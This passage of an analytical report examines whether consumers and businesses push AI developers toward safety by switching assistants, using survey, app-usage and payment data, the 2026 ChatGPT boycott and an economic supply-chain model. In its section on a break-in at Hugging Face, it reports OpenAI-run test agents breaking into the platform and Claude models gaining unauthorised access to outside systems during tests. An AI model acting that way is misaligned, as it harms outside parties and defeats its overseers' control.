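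The European right also leaves out some of the most useful data. It covers what people typed and what a service observed about them, but not what the service inferred or generated, as The AI Downside's *Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?* (2026) explains. If a user has mentioned three school runs and a nut allergy, the right covers those messages, but it may not cover a profile describing a busy parent who needs quick, nut-free recipes. If a new assistant can import the old messages, it could draw the same conclusions from them.

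Google's import tool is unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. People there have some of the strongest legal rights to export their data, but they can't use one of the most complete tools for bringing it into another assistant.

### How often people use several assistants

Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, collected 388 survey responses in late 2025, mainly through Reddit forums about AI and productivity and through professional networks. Of 170 active users who gave complete answers, 82.4% had used two or more models in the past six months, and 52.9% had used three or more. Economists call using several competing providers at once "multi-homing".

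The survey also asked each assistant's users whether they had switched to it from a different main assistant. The table shows the share who had. The Gemini and Grok percentages are calculated from the paper's counts of switchers and users.

| Assistant | Users who had switched to it | Share of its users | Switchers who came from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 8 of 19 | 42.1% | 6 |
| Claude | 14 of 45 | 31.1% | 11 |
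| Gemini | 21 of about 89 | about 24% | 18 |
| Grok | 6 of 26 | about 23% | 5 |
| ChatGPT | 12 of 139 | 8.6% | |

ChatGPT's figure is low because most of its users started with it, so few could have switched to it. The figure doesn't measure how often users leave. There were 40 moves from ChatGPT to the four rivals in the table and 12 in the other direction. The samples are small, so Mistral's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 65%. People who change their main assistant may also keep using the old one.

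Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are negligible without measuring them. Opening a second chatbot in another browser tab takes almost no effort, but moving two years of work to it takes more. Long-term memory was one of the features their respondents most often wished for, so many of them may not yet have had much stored memory to lose by switching.

The survey's respondents are unusually likely to experiment. Almost 80% used AI daily, and software developers were the largest occupational group. People who answer a survey on an AI forum have probably read about several models and may enjoy comparing them. In Zou's broader sample, only about 43% used different assistants for different kinds of task. The 82.4% figure therefore describes enthusiasts, though they may be the careful minority who could protect other users by leaving a developer.

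Even these users would not all leave if they had an obvious reason to. Of the 69 paying ChatGPT users asked about a 25% price rise, 20.3% said they would switch to a competitor, 14.5% would stop using AI tools, 21.7% would choose a cheaper plan, and 43.5% would change nothing. Unlike a price rise, which every subscriber can see, a difference in safety is visible to few of them.

### Adding an assistant without leaving the old one

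Multi-homing, or using several assistants at once, makes it easier to leave any one of them. A ChatGPT user can try Claude on one task a week and let it build up memories while those in ChatGPT are still available. By the time they cancel, they may have little to lose. They can also stop asking one assistant medical questions as soon as they distrust its answers, without moving anything else. They are then still customers and can keep complaining, so the developer does not lose its most persistent critics in the way Hirschman feared.

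But people may add a safer assistant and keep the old one. ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT, according to the Apptopia figures discussed earlier. In the example where the developer stood to lose $13.2 million a year, suppose the users who would have left cut their use by 13.5% instead, and revenue fell in proportion. The developer would lose only $1.8 million. If everyone who saw the safety gap did the same, it would lose $8.9 million. The developer loses no revenue from a subscriber who cuts back but keeps paying, and may save money on computing.

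People may also choose an assistant for each task by ability alone. Users in the survey by Awan and colleagues rated Claude highest for technical work and ChatGPT highest for learning and communication. Someone might move their programming to a more candid assistant but still discuss a failing marriage with a flattering one. The candid assistant's developer would gain a customer, but the user would still be exposed to flattery in the conversations where it could do the most harm.

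Using several assistants can weaken safeguards that protect other people. If an assistant refuses a dangerous request 90% of the time, a person who asks once has a 10% chance of getting help. If they ask three such assistants and the refusals are independent, the chance is 27%. They don't have to cancel anything, and the developer that refused may not notice. Some users want fewer restrictions. Grok's users rated its content policy as their most important reason for choosing it, and Awan and colleagues found that complaints about censorship were five times as common as complaints about sycophancy. Most of those complaints probably concerned harmless requests, but a laxer assistant also helps people who make dangerous ones.

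### Agents with access to files and accounts

An agent carries out tasks for its user, such as editing documents, sending email or making bookings. It combines a model with a harness, the software that supplies tools, memory, files and permissions. The Data Transfer Initiative argues that agents hold richer personal data than chatbots do, and that it is less clear where this data is stored. A chat history is a list of messages that another service can read, whereas the information an agent has about how someone works may be spread across saved preferences, folders, permissions and instructions for particular tools.

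The largest developers sell the model and the harness together, which makes them harder to separate. For example, Claude can carry what it remembers from chats into tasks in Cowork, Anthropic's agent product, according to the company's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. A user who came to distrust the model would have to replace the harness too. They would also have to decide whether to trust a new company with their passwords and files.

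Some features of agents make leaving easier. The user's documents and email usually stay where they were, and a new agent can read them. Vonk describes the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting assistants to files and apps, which means users don't need a separate connector for every assistant. If people could keep an independent harness and change only the model, switching might become easier than it is with chatbots. In *Protocols and Power*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) suggest using the protocol to make memory portable as well, but think the main difficulty is giving companies a reason to do it.

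No one seems to have directly measured the cost of leaving an agent. It is probably rising for people who use one developer's complete package. If reconnecting accounts and rebuilding routines took two hours of the user's time, valued at $20 an hour, the $40 cost would be enough to keep the user in the earlier example with assistant A, even if every memory carried over.

But an agent can also do more damage than a chatbot, such as deleting files or sending money to the wrong person. A user who would pay $2,000 to avoid such a failure would gain $216 a year by moving from A to B, more than five times the cost of reconnecting everything. They would move if they knew the failure rates, but almost no users know them.

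## When users left over a developer's conduct

Few users can estimate how often an assistant fails, but they can form an opinion of its developer from the news. In February and March 2026, many Americans deleted ChatGPT over a contract OpenAI had signed with the military. This is the clearest case so far of people leaving an assistant because of its developer's conduct.

### How the boycott began

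The campaign against ChatGPT started before the contract and for other reasons. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* describes how activists used Reddit, Instagram and their own websites in early February to urge people to cancel their paid plans. They objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a group supporting President Donald Trump, and that US immigration authorities used OpenAI's technology to screen job applicants, according to Analytics Insight. The organisers reported about 17,000 sign-ups at that stage.

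Later that month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes" or lose its contract. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On Friday 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label that usually applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

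Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman announced an agreement to run the company's models on the Pentagon's classified network. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, puts the value of the deal at up to $200 million. Altman said the agreement contained the same core limits that Anthropic had demanded, including a ban on domestic mass surveillance. Many users were unconvinced and spread the slogan "Cancel ChatGPT". Some wrote guides to deleting an account and moving to Claude.

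QuitGPT's organisers also tried to make people aware of other assistants. "People think ChatGPT is the only chatbot in the game," their website said, according to Euronews (2026). They recommended Claude, Gemini and several smaller services they considered more private, and warned people against Grok.

### What a 295% rise means

The most widely quoted figures come from Sensor Tower. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that US uninstalls of ChatGPT's app rose 295% on Saturday 28 February compared with the day before. US downloads of ChatGPT fell 13%, while Claude's rose 51%, after rising 37% on Friday.

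A 295% rise means uninstalls almost quadrupled, but Lee does not say how many people had been uninstalling the app before. Suppose 100 million Americans had the app and 0.05% of them, or 50,000 people, deleted it on an ordinary day. A 295% rise would bring the day's total to 197,500, about 0.2% of users. Over the first four days, average daily uninstalls were 200% above their level in the previous month, which in this example would mean 400,000 extra deletions, or 0.4% of users. If the ordinary rate were a tenth as high, the extra deletions would amount to only 0.04% of users.

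Deleting an app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and people can still use ChatGPT's website. Many people use assistants less at weekends, so not all changes from Friday to Saturday reflect the news. ChatGPT's daily American users fell 13% that Saturday, but Lee puts them only 2% below the previous week.

Analytics firms disagreed even about whether some figures rose or fell. Sensor Tower found that ChatGPT's American downloads fell another 5% on Sunday. Similarweb estimated that they rose by almost 4%, to 312,210, according to Digiday's *In graphic detail*. Similarweb put Claude's downloads that day at 185,510, about 76,000 more than on Saturday.

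The organisers' counts are even harder to interpret. According to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*, they said in early March that more than 1.5 million people had "taken action", which could mean cancelling a subscription, sharing a boycott message or registering on the website. The claimed total later reached 2.5 million, and psstpsst writes in *Raving Against the Machine* that the campaign mobilised over four million people to cancel their subscriptions. Willison notes in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that ChatGPT had about 50 million paying consumers in February. Four million cancellations would have been 8% of them, and there seems to be no independent evidence of a loss that large.

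In *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, Alberto estimates what OpenAI would lose if 10 million people left, which he thinks is more than actually did. If 5% of them were paying $20 a month, OpenAI would lose $10 million a month, or $120 million a year. That is 0.4% of the roughly $30 billion in revenue it was aiming for in 2026.

### What lasted

ChatGPT seems to have lost few users overall. Daniel McCarthy, a marketing professor at the University of Maryland, said in April that OpenAI's active users had been "basically flat" right after the dispute, while Anthropic's went "way up", according to the Robert H. Smith School of Business's *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (2026). He thinks the dispute drew new people to AI assistants in general, which made up for those who left ChatGPT.

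This interpretation draws on research that McCarthy and three co-authors, including Cohen and Hage-Youssef, had done before the boycott. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* examined 15 model launches between May 2023 and December 2025. In the 30 days after a launch, the total number of people using assistants each day grew by an average of 13.7%. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, Claude's daily users doubled, but ChatGPT's also increased.

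Cohen and colleagues acknowledge they cannot show that the launches caused this growth. The market more than tripled during their study, so most 30-day periods would have shown some increase. A boycott also differs from a launch because it gives people a reason to leave one company. If rivals' gains haven't hurt ChatGPT only because the market was expanding, a boycott could do more damage once the market stops growing. Daily use of chatbot apps in the United States has been falling since May.

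ChatGPT was already losing market share before the boycott. Blacker (2026), in *Gen AI Chatbots*, reports that its share of daily chatbot-app users in the United States fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, or about 2 percentage points a month. By April 2026 it was 38.1%, according to the May issue of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). If the earlier decline had continued at the same rate, the share would have been about 39%. This forecast is crude, but it suggests that the boycott could account for only about one point of the drop.

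Claude's gains were larger and lasted longer. Its share in the same data rose from 1.5% in January to 13.1% in April. ChatGPT regained its lead in daily downloads on 6 March, after trailing for five days, and Claude's downloads in August were 57% below their March peak. But Claude's number of daily users kept rising until June, and in August Apptopia found it only 12.4% below its June peak.

A survey by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos avoids some of the problems with app data because it sampled American adults at random. The share who had used Claude in the past week was 3.0% on 3–5 March, 4.4% ten days later and 4.3% in early April. The survey began after the first weekend of the boycott, so it misses any initial jump. The increase is also statistically uncertain and would not be significant after a correction for testing ten services at once.

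Many of Claude's new users probably kept ChatGPT. In May, 65.8% of Americans who used Claude's app also used ChatGPT, up from 58.3% in January, according to the June issue of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). The exact levels are doubtful. Apptopia also found that 3.7% of ChatGPT's users used Claude. Together, these figures imply that Claude had about 6% as many users as ChatGPT, but its share of daily users in April was about a third of ChatGPT's. Still, the proportion of Claude's users who also used ChatGPT would probably have fallen if most newcomers had stopped using ChatGPT.

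Claude also gained paying customers. Card payments by about 28 million American consumers suggest that the number paying for Claude rose by roughly 75% between January and mid-May, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). The gains continued after a spike in March, although ChatGPT was still better at keeping new sign-ups. Frommer (2026) reports in *Claude is getting consumers to spend real money on AI* that the average paying Claude customer spent $63 in March, compared with $22 for OpenAI.

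ChatGPT kept growing despite this. It had about 900 million weekly users in February and 1.2 billion in November. Its paying users passed 100 million on 2 December, twice the February figure, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网.

### Why people chose Claude

Claude was already becoming more popular before the dispute. The share of its app users who left each month fell from 55% in August 2025 to 36% in February 2026. Its share of daily users more than doubled in February, and most of that growth came before OpenAI's deal. The March issue of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) therefore attributes Claude's success largely to a better product and to advertising that encouraged people to install the app. But Apptopia published this before Claude's largest gains, when its share rose from about 4% in February to 13.1% in April.

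Advertising helped too. Claude was 42nd on Apple's App Store chart before Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials, which mocked OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. It then rose into the top 10 and stayed there until the Pentagon dispute pushed it to first place. Some people may have switched because they disliked advertisements rather than because of the dispute.

Card data also showed the steepest rise in new Claude subscribers between late January and the end of February, according to EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI*. Anthropic's standoff with the Pentagon was in the news for part of that period, but OpenAI didn't sign its agreement until the period's second-last day. Many of these subscribers must have joined before OpenAI had a contract to protest against.

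Politics also mattered. Trump had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", and people explaining why they were leaving ChatGPT cited Brockman's donation, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*. Someone who opposed Trump could have switched to Claude without any view on military AI. Others may have downloaded it because it was suddenly famous. Gemini had no part in the dispute, yet its American downloads rose 9% that Saturday, against an average daily rise of 2% over the previous month.

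Anthropic's new memory import tool made moving easier, but it can't explain why so many people wanted to move that weekend. It may have affected how many stayed, since people who import their saved memories have less reason to return to ChatGPT. There seem to be no figures on how many newcomers used it.

The timing suggests that the dispute caused much of the sudden rise around 28 February, while the product and its advertising explain more of the growth before and after. Nobody has measured how much each contributed. That would require asking people why they switched, ideally at the time, because they may later give the most admirable of several reasons.

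### Did users reward safety?

Anthropic's refusal was about what a customer could do with its models. Users could learn little from it about whether Claude gives dangerous advice, resists misuse by criminals or has hidden aims, since a developer could refuse all military work and still release a badly tested model.

In the same week, Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training more powerful models if it could not guarantee that they were safe. Dropping the pledge mattered more for catastrophic risk than a single contract did, but it did not stop Claude's rise. Digiday concluded that the public was responding to "the fight it can see — not the fine print it can't".

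The boycott did not reliably direct people to safer developers either. QuitGPT recommended Gemini, although the AI Safety Index that July graded Google DeepMind below OpenAI. The contrast over military work was also less sharp than it seemed. In April, S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) noted reports that US forces were still using Claude in operations while Anthropic and the Pentagon argued over safeguards.

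Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons protect people, many of whom are not customers of any AI company. Some boycotters were therefore willing to give up a product they liked for the sake of others.

### What the two companies did next

OpenAI responded within days. Altman wrote that the company "shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday" and planned to amend the agreement to say that the government would not use OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. He also called the government's treatment of Anthropic a "very bad decision".

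The backlash probably contributed to this change, but it is hard to say whether lost customers mattered more than bad publicity. OpenAI acted before it could have known how many subscribers it would lose, as it did when it withdrew HH, the flattering update, in 2025. OpenAI kept the contract. In Alberto's scenario, losing 10 million users would cost $120 million a year, while the contract was worth up to $200 million and could lead to more government work. Ordinary users cannot check how the military uses a model on a classified network.

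Anthropic, by contrast, lost a customer for being too restrictive. If its contract was also worth $200 million, about 265,000 new subscribers paying $63 a month would bring in as much in a year, as would about 830,000 paying $20. Most of the new subscribers chose the $20 plan, according to EMARKETER. Consumer subscriptions could plausibly have replaced the contract's revenue, though these figures ignore the cost of serving the subscribers.

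They could not so easily offset the supply-chain label, which might lead companies that work for the Pentagon to avoid Claude as well. Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute praised Anthropic for holding its position despite "potentially crippling policy responses", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic promised to challenge the label in court.

A government can therefore put more pressure on a developer than an ordinary customer can. If it wants fewer restrictions, it can cancel its own contracts and discourage other customers. Consumers who support a restriction can only offer their own subscriptions.

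Governments can also demand more caution. In June, the US government made Anthropic take Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its strongest models, offline because of a disputed method of bypassing their safeguards. The Next Web thought the clash had helped Claude with consumers, as in March, but the card data it cites end in mid-May, before the shutdown. Apptopia found that Claude's daily users peaked in June and then declined.

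### Grok and the sexualised images

Around the start of 2026, people on Elon Musk's social network X used xAI's chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. The scandal made news around the world. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and xAI restricted the feature in January.

Grok's share of daily chatbot-app users in the United States nevertheless rose from 12% in December to 15.2% in January, a record at the time, and was still above 15% in February. Blacker's figures do not show whether it would have grown faster without the scandal. Apptopia also found that Grok's users were spending more time in the app than in the previous August and were less likely to leave.

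Grok's daily American users did fall later, by 28.2% between April and June, Apptopia reported in July. Heavy users made up a growing share of those who remained, so those who left were mostly casual users. Given the delay, the scandal is unlikely to have been the main cause. Claude was growing quickly in those months, and the share of Grok users who also used Claude nearly tripled between January and May, to 11.1%.

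People in the photographs who had never used Grok could not punish xAI by leaving. Some users may have come for the permissive image tool. The scandal also gave Grok publicity, and X kept promoting it to people who already used the network. Regulators had more obvious ways to pressure xAI than its customers did.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The break-in was much closer than a military contract to the catastrophic risks that worry safety researchers, because the agents were acting outside OpenAI's control. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of weak safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Eight other states had sued in October, but over harm to ChatGPT's users, especially children.

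Usage data show no sign that people left ChatGPT over the break-in. Daily use of most chatbot apps in the United States was flat or falling that July, according to Apptopia, but the market had been shrinking since May. EconoTimes reported that ChatGPT had an estimated 61.35 billion sessions worldwide in September, a record. Its share of visits to chatbot websites was also higher in October than in May.

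OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50% between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). The release of GPT-6 in September probably accounts for some of this growth and could have hidden a small loss of customers over the break-in.

OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing. At the end of November its annualised revenue, roughly what it would earn in a year at the current rate, was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for. Insiders blamed the poor reception of its new model, GPT-6.2, and Forlini (2026) also links the model to the slowdown in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 only on 17 November, so the model can't explain October's flat revenue. The lawsuits may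 have played some part, though none of the reports links them to the slowdown.

Users had several reasons not to react to the break-in. It happened in a test, it did not affect their own chats, and most of them had probably never heard of the victim company. There was also no obvious rival to reward, since Anthropic disclosed that same month that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests.

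### What made users move

| | OpenAI's Pentagon deal | Grok's images | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people objected to | A decision by the company's leaders | A feature and its weak safeguards | A failure during testing |
| Rival that had just done the opposite | Anthropic | None that stood out | None |
| Campaign to leave | Already under way | None as prominent | None as prominent |
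| Usage in the next few months | ChatGPT stayed close to its earlier trend, while Claude grew sharply | Grok rose, then fell from spring | ChatGPT reached a record |

The Pentagon dispute was easy to understand. One company refused the terms, and another signed a deal hours later. Users knew at once which assistant to try instead, without having to read a system card or compare failure rates. The choice was less simple in the other two events.

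Activists were already telling people how to leave, which also helped. The historian Rutger Bregman, whom Alberto quotes, argues that the boycotts of Nestlé in 1977 and Bud Light in 2023 succeeded because they were "narrow and easy", with a clear target and good alternatives. QuitGPT had both. A campaign to make every developer test its models more thoroughly would have no single target, and users would have no obvious alternative.

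The seriousness of the danger seems to have mattered less. The break-in was arguably the strongest of the three warnings about AI safety, yet it had no visible effect on usage. This pattern would give developers more reason to avoid embarrassing decisions than to prevent technical failures, especially failures their rivals share.

Three events are too few to support a firm rule. One of them led many users to move. If the three were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such scandals that make users move would run from about 1% to 91%. But they are not a random sample, because all three became famous. They also differ in so many ways that no single feature can explain the results. If Anthropic had also signed the Pentagon's terms, users might have been just as angry with OpenAI but stayed.

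## Whether business customers are stricter

Businesses have more power over a developer than the people who deleted ChatGPT, and often more reason to use it. Their contracts can be very large. A consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026), about what two million people on a $20 monthly plan pay in a year. A company can also assign staff to compare suppliers, so its choice depends less on habit.

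Some businesses can detect failures that are far too rare for one person to notice. Airbnb's customer support assistant handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). In the earlier example, one keen user needed 29 years to tell a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 100,000. A company with Airbnb's traffic could split it between two such models and tell them apart in under three days, if someone recognised the failures. But it would learn only how the models perform in customer support, which reveals very little about whether they would help someone make a weapon.

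Businesses may also have to pay for a model's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave them wrong information about bereavement fares. The sum was only about 800 Canadian dollars, but a bank or hospital could lose far more.

Insurers could add to the pressure by charging less to firms that use safer models, much as some cyber insurers ask for better password security. To do this they need records of past claims, which are hard to build up when developers replace their models every few months. In late 2025 several American insurers instead asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. An exclusion gives a firm a reason to be careful, because the firm bears the whole loss, but doesn't help the firm work out which model is safer.

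### A model of the supply chain

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Nikita Tsoy works out how much a developer and its business customers would spend on safety if all of them cared only about profit. One developer supplies a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. They act in this order:

1. The developer decides how much safety data to collect and train on.
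2. Each firm bargains separately with the developer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The firms compete for customers by choosing how much to sell.

Only the travel agencies bear the losses from accidents. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency pays the fine or suffers the damage to its reputation. The developer cares about safety only because agencies will pay more for a safer model.

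An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

cost = c₀ + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

The term c₀ is the cost that would remain after perfect safety training, and b sets how expensive avoidable accidents are. The variable k is the agency's own safety data, and n is the developer's. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the developer's general data is less useful for the agency's particular task, and β measures how quickly accidents fall as data grows. If ρ is 0.5, then 10,000 examples from the developer help as much as 100 of the agency's own. If β is also 0.5, the agency needs four times as much data in total to halve its avoidable accident costs.

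Competing agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from the others. It counts those customers as a gain, although the industry as a whole gains nothing when they move. Tsoy's formulas imply that an agency values a cut in its own costs more than the industry does by a factor of

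(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

where m is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their services are. With five agencies and a γ of 0.5, the factor is 2.3. If β is 1, each agency then aims for 53% more safety data than the industry would choose.

That may still be too little for everyone else. Tsoy also calculates the best level for the firms and their customers together, counting what customers gain from their purchases. In the same example, the agencies fall about 3% short of it, and this measure leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers. More competitors also do not always mean more safety. Going from two agencies to five lowers each one's target by about 17%, because each sells less and so gains less from cutting its costs.

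The developer may collect too little safety data even to maximise the industry's profit, because it pays for all of the data but recovers only part of the benefit through fees. If it has the same bargaining power as the agencies, charges a fixed subscription and faces a ρ of 0.5, it collects only a quarter of the profit-maximising amount as long as the agencies are also adding their own data. It collects even less if it charges by use. The agencies would all be better off if they jointly paid it to collect more, but each bargains with it separately.

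In that case the agencies make up the whole shortfall. Their customers are as safe as if the developer had done the work, but several firms each pay for what the developer could have done once. Nobody makes up the shortfall for harms that cost the agencies nothing, such as fraud against strangers.

When an appendix adds rival developers, fees fall but spending on safety stays the same, which is discouraging for market discipline. However, the simplest version assigns agencies to developers at random, before anyone has compared how safe the models are. Agencies therefore can't choose a developer for its safety, and market discipline depends on that choice. Making the developer share the agencies' existing liability also changes only the fee, because the developer passes the cost on.

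Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and considers only less serious errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. This exclusion matters a lot because agencies in Tsoy's model buy safety in response to accidents that keep appearing in their accounts. If a terrorist used the same AI system to make a biological weapon, the disaster would not appear in those accounts beforehand, and probably not afterward either. Tsoy's model supports the idea that business customers will demand polite and accurate chatbots, but it gives no reason to expect them to demand protection against catastrophe.

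### How readily businesses change models

The best public data on switching comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection, so changing models takes very little work. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, used three months of OpenRouter's records to see what happened when new models came out.

Customers adopted good new models quickly, and demand settled within a few weeks. But they did not always abandon a competitor to do so. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the obvious fall in use was for its own previous model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Use of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro grew without an obvious fall in the use of any rival that Fradkin examined.

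Some customers stayed with Claude even though a rival was cheaper and scored higher on a coding test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens (the fragments of words that models process) and scored 60.4%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had a stronger brand, a better fit with particular coding tools, or strengths that the test didn't measure. If customers stayed because of the brand or the fit, they may also be slow to leave over safety.

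Many apps already use several models. The coding tools Cline and Roo Code both relied most on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but also made heavy use of Gemini and DeepSeek. The developers of such an app can move work away from a model they distrust without building anything new. But the data cover only each app's total use, so a typical user of Cline might still rely on a single model.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) followed OpenRouter's customers for longer, using records of more than 100 trillion tokens. Most groups of new users soon drifted away from a model, but about 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro that June, were still using it in the fifth month. The researchers think these customers had found the first model that could do a particular job and then built their systems around it. A safety problem would have to be serious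 to make them rebuild those systems.

Price also seemed to matter little. Models priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This compares different products, and the better ones tend to cost more, so it doesn't show how use would change if one developer raised its price. The lead authors work for OpenRouter and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

Newer figures come from Ramp, a corporate card and payments company. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that 44.8% of Ramp's American business customers paid Anthropic in October 2026, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 56.8% paid for any AI. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both, which is half of those that bought AI. These firms already have an account with a rival developer and staff who know how to use its products.

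Business customers' spending is uneven. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) puts Ramp's sample at more than 85,000 businesses, so 1% of it is around 850 companies. A few hundred buyers could put far more pressure on a developer than the ChatGPT boycott did. In the earlier scenario, losing ten million consumers would reduce OpenAI's revenue by only 0.4%. But the biggest spenders are mostly technology and finance companies backed by venture capital, and they may care more about speed than caution.

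| Source | Customers covered | Important omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Fradkin | Apps and developers on OpenRouter, early 2025 | ChatGPT's own app, the coding tool Cursor, and many uses other than coding and role-play |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | OpenRouter's users up to November 2025 | Large companies' direct contracts, and models that firms run themselves |
| Kharazian | American businesses that pay through Ramp, October 2026 | Other businesses, free use, and downloaded models that cost nothing |

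The two OpenRouter studies miss many of the buyers who should be strictest. A hospital or bank is more likely to sign a contract directly with a developer, after a long review, than to pick a model from OpenRouter's list. Kharazian's figures include some larger companies, but they count a firm as a customer in any month it makes even a small payment.

### What firms select for

It is hard to tell how much weight business buyers give to safety, because they often describe what they want in broader terms. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* names costs and trust as things that matter to large companies. A buyer who says it trusts a supplier may mean that the supplier keeps data private, has few outages or offers models that behave well. Few public surveys seem to separate safety from security, reliability, privacy and price, so what firms buy is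 a better guide than what they say.

Many American firms are choosing AI models for their low price, or using free ones. They are adopting Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, attributes this to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to that of the best American models. Its three main examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

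The savings can be large. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, compares the cost of running the same tests on different models. The tests cost $5,631 on Claude Fable 5 and $712 on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. The strongest Chinese models can cost more than GLM-5.2, as with Kimi K3, which cost $2,437 to test.

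A company that saves money this way may be passing risk on to its customers. Suppose a safer model costs one cent more per conversation and cuts serious failures from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. With 80,000 conversations a day, the company would pay an extra $292,000 a year to prevent about 2,600 failures, or about $111 each. If a failure costs a guest $1,000 but the company only $50 in refunds and staff time, the company will choose the cheaper model.

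American security agencies have warned about Chinese models, including in a joint advisory in September 2026. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies will, "as always", ignore security and safety to save money at first. His claim goes further than the evidence. The two committees opened their investigation in April, so some of the companies had probably chosen their models before the September advisory. Airbnb runs its version on servers in the United States, which reduces the risk to its customers' privacy. A model that is risky for a power station may also be adequate for answering questions about a booking.

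The House Homeland Security Committee also warns that ordinary tests may not reveal how these models differ in behaviour and security. Airbnb could therefore test a model carefully on its own work and still miss a weakness. The committee's report argues for a tougher policy towards China, and its main concern is national security, which only partly overlaps with safety as defined here.

Open weights also weaken customers' threat to leave. According to Bot Mutiny, neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had given a Chinese developer any money or signed a lasting contract with one. If Airbnb dropped Alibaba's Qwen models over a safety problem, Alibaba would lose no revenue. Tsoy finds that total spending on safety is generally lower with open-weight models, because their users do not benefit from the extra safety work that a paid developer would do. A firm can add its own safeguards, but they protect only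 the people who use its version. The committee says that anyone can remove the safeguards from one of Zhipu's models with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

More businesses are also paying the least careful American developer, SpaceXAI, which makes Grok and has one of the worst reputations for safety. The share of Ramp's customers paying it rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October, the fastest growth that month. xAI had failed the Future of Life Institute's safety index in July, and the scandal over Grok's sexualised images was less than a year old. Kharazian credits the growth to SpaceXAI's coding product and a popular agent. Most businesses still don't pay for Grok, and some may be avoiding it over safety.

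### Whether Anthropic's growth shows that safety sells

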